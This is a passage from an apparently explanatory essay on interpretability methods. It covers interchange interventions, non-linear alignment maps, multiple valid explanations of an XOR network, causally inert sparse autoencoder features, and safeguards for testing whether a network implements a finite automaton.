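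*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* confirms experimentally that this can happen. With non-linear maps, small networks with random weights reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on hierarchical equality. Untrained Pythia language models reached 100 per cent on the task about the two names, although they cannot do the task. The smallest trained Pythia models also aligned with the algorithm, and they can't do the task either.

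The flexible maps also hid a real difference between layers. In networks trained for hierarchical equality, researchers using linear maps found the algorithm more easily in the first layer than in later ones. This difference disappeared when they used more flexible maps.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem the theorem raises. In the example, no rotation can turn a single row number into three separate coordinates. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in linear subspaces, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. A strict limit on the map may miss a real mechanism, while a loose one lets everything pass, and the researchers see no principled way to choose between them.

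Experimenters who limit themselves to linear maps can still swap some features that lie on curves. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a curve, but six linear dimensions contain nearly all of that curve, so a linear map is enough to swap the count. However, a linear map can also produce a meaningless result. Makelov and colleagues used a single direction to affect the answer through an MLP with random weights.

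As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for perfect interchange accuracy on the name task, an effect of training that the theorem does not cover. An experimenter could therefore report accuracy for several kinds of map, from single neurons to flexible functions, on both the trained network and an untrained one. If only the trained network passes with a simple map, training has made the algorithm's variables easier to find. An experimenter can't infer what the trained network learned from a high score if the untrained network passes with the same map.

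### Several explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is the parity machine's answer for strings of two symbols. The network was small enough for them to try every possible explanation of certain kinds.

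One approach was to list the network's subcircuits and keep those that gave the right answer on their own, which yielded many perfect circuits. The next step was to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and the same circuit turned out to have several valid interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "true", but an AND gate if only 2 does.

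Their other approach was to start with candidate algorithms and look for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and each matched at several places in the network. More than one algorithm can compute XOR. For example, "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

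Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible reply, that an explanation need not be unique. It may be enough that it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Philosophers of science also accept that several explanations of one thing can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude these harmless cases by requiring all their explanations to address the same behaviour at the same level of detail. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria or several complementary kinds of evidence.

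The pragmatic reply works well for XOR, which has only four inputs, because the surviving explanations all predict the same answer for each one. For a language model, two explanations can agree on every tested prompt and disagree on an untested one. An engineer relying on either would then need to know which was right.

For automata, part of the ambiguity disappears in theory. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any deterministic automaton with the right outputs on every string either is the smallest such automaton or divides that automaton's states more finely, ignoring unreachable states. A machine that counts the 1s exactly and one that keeps only their parity are therefore compatible, because the first divides the second's states more finely. But the theorem doesn't determine where the network stores the states or how it computes them, and it applies only when the outputs are known for all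 strings. A finite set of test strings always fits several different machines.

### Features that match a variable without affecting it

A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder usually begins with features that resemble the variables of an automaton. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because sparse autoencoders can give interpretable-looking features even for a transformer with random weights. (The high label scores on random structure that Joshi and colleagues mention come from work by Heap and colleagues in 2025.)

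A trained network can have the opposite problem, where it must be tracking a variable but the matching feature has no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. In one language, an expression is either a digit or an operator followed by one, two or three further expressions. To know when to stop, a writer needs to count how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1. Each digit lowers it by 1, a two-part operator raises it by 1 and a three-part operator raises it by 2. For the sequence "three-part operator, 8, two-part operator, 6", the count goes to 3, 2, 3 and then 2.

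More than 99 per cent of the transformer's strings were valid, so it must have had some mechanism for stopping at the right point. Menon and colleagues found a feature in the output of its first block that was active when exactly one expression was missing. They gave the model unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the feature at its highest value, at zero or at the negative of its highest value. In all 12 cases, the model wrote exactly as many expressions as the string needed, even when the string needed only one more and the feature should have mattered most.

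A feature for adjectives, in a model of simple English sentences, gave the same result. Fixing it at a range of values hardly changed how many adjectives the model wrote or how often its sentences were grammatical.

The models may still have had a counter and represented parts of speech, with the information spread across several features or in something the autoencoder missed. The autoencoders were also very sensitive to their settings. With the usual penalty on feature strengths, almost none of the strings that the bracket model wrote from the reconstructions were valid. Still, the experiment could detect causal effects, because autoencoders trained with an extra term that rewarded such effects often produced features that changed the output.

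Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows how a learned feature can match a known one perfectly and still do nothing. In his toy model, 22 known features share eight dimensions. He counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the autoencoder's dictionary was nearly parallel to it, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, meaning the matching unit was never active when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of the 22 were inert.

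Some of these failures arise because the toy model stores two features in opposite directions along one line. A dictionary unit on that line matches both features but becomes active for only one. Ablating the unit therefore has no effect on the other feature, although pushing the activations along the same line changes that feature strongly. A null result from ablation can come from the autoencoder rather than the model. In Bal's much smaller test on GPT-2 Small, seven of 83 concepts had a matching feature, and one of the seven was inert.

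The effect of an intervention depends on how the output responds when the activations change, which ordinary text may not reveal. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this claim. Natural prompts show the output only for the activations they produce. Two models could give the same outputs for all of those activations and still respond differently when the activations are pushed in a new direction, so no score based only on observed activations and outputs can determine the effect of an intervention.

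The experimenter can calculate it approximately from the model's gradients, however. Guo and colleagues define

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the activation, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to it, ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output and E is the average over prompts. For ablations of single features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, gradients predicted correctly whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from linear probes were right in only 17 to 35 per cent. That is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the probes read only the last position. If a feature is never active there, the probe predicts no change at all, which is wrong whenever the ablation has an effect.

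In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after seeing the results. Gradients are accurate only for small changes, so they help to choose features for an intervention but don't replace the intervention.

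Other results are more favourable to features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its variants, the kind that a table of the last token would use as states. In 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer they tested, ablating such features significantly lowered the score of the corresponding token. The effects were often small, averaging 0.52 on the logit scale for digits but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

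The effects also depended on the autoencoder. On the same base model, ablating features from two families of autoencoders had lasting effects. After ablation of features from a third family, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. A feature may therefore seem necessary with one autoencoder and redundant with another, even in the same model. Cho and colleagues rule out the activation function and suspect the cause is how each family was trained.

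### What an automaton claim needs to survive

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the current search for circuits resembles work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. An extracted automaton needs stronger safeguards against these errors than one written beforehand, because the researcher chose its states after seeing the activations that are supposed to confirm it.

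One safeguard is to fix the alignment map before the test. The researcher writes down the layer and positions, the features or dimensions that hold the state, how active a feature must be to count as on, and how complicated the map may be. How the researcher fits the map also matters. Makelov and colleagues trained their direction to change the answer, which favours directions that act through a dormant path. Gurnee and colleagues instead calculated the average activation for each character count, without using the model's output. Passing a causal test is more informative for a map of that kind, because the map was not fitted to pass it. The researcher can still check for a dormant path by removing the disconnected part of the change and by patching the whole component.

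The researcher should then repeat the entire procedure, including the search for a map, on a network with random weights. Reusing the map from the trained network would be too easy a control, because that map would almost certainly fail on the random network. In the easiest case of the hidden Markov experiments, an untrained network nearly matched the trained one's transition table. Random directions in the trained network test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Randomising a single component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, tests whether that component's learned weights matter.

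Rival automata have to be tested with the same interventions. Suppose the data contain only strings of five symbols with at most three 1s. The parity machine fits these strings, but so does a capped counter that counts the 1s up to three, stays at three after that, and answers odd when the count is one or three. The two machines give the same answer on every ordinary run over these strings, but a swap can distinguish them. The base string is 0 0 0 1 0, which has the answer odd without a swap, and the swap happens after the third symbol.

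| Source string | Parity machine | Capped counter | Network that ignores the swapped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | even | even | odd |
| 1 1 1 0 0 | even | odd | odd |

The first swap tests whether the network uses the state at all. The second creates the equivalent of a string with four 1s, which does not occur in the data, so it shows which of the two machines describes the network better. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A researcher should choose swaps for which the competing automata predict different results, and should report automata as equally good if no available swap can distinguish them.

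Finally, the map and the automaton should work on inputs that were not used to choose them. Wu and colleagues ask for training on many examples and testing on separate ones, which would have exposed a direction that only returns one source's answer. But testing on new inputs cannot rule out an overly flexible map, because a map that has learned to compute parity will also compute it correctly for new strings.

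For features in a language model, new inputs should include other kinds of text, tested under the same conditions as the strictest test for an edge. A researcher who built the four-state diagram from simple HTML pages could try it on pages with links inside their tags, which it does not cover. Adding a state for links would fix the diagram, but the larger diagram would be a new hypothesis and would need testing on pages the researcher had not yet used.
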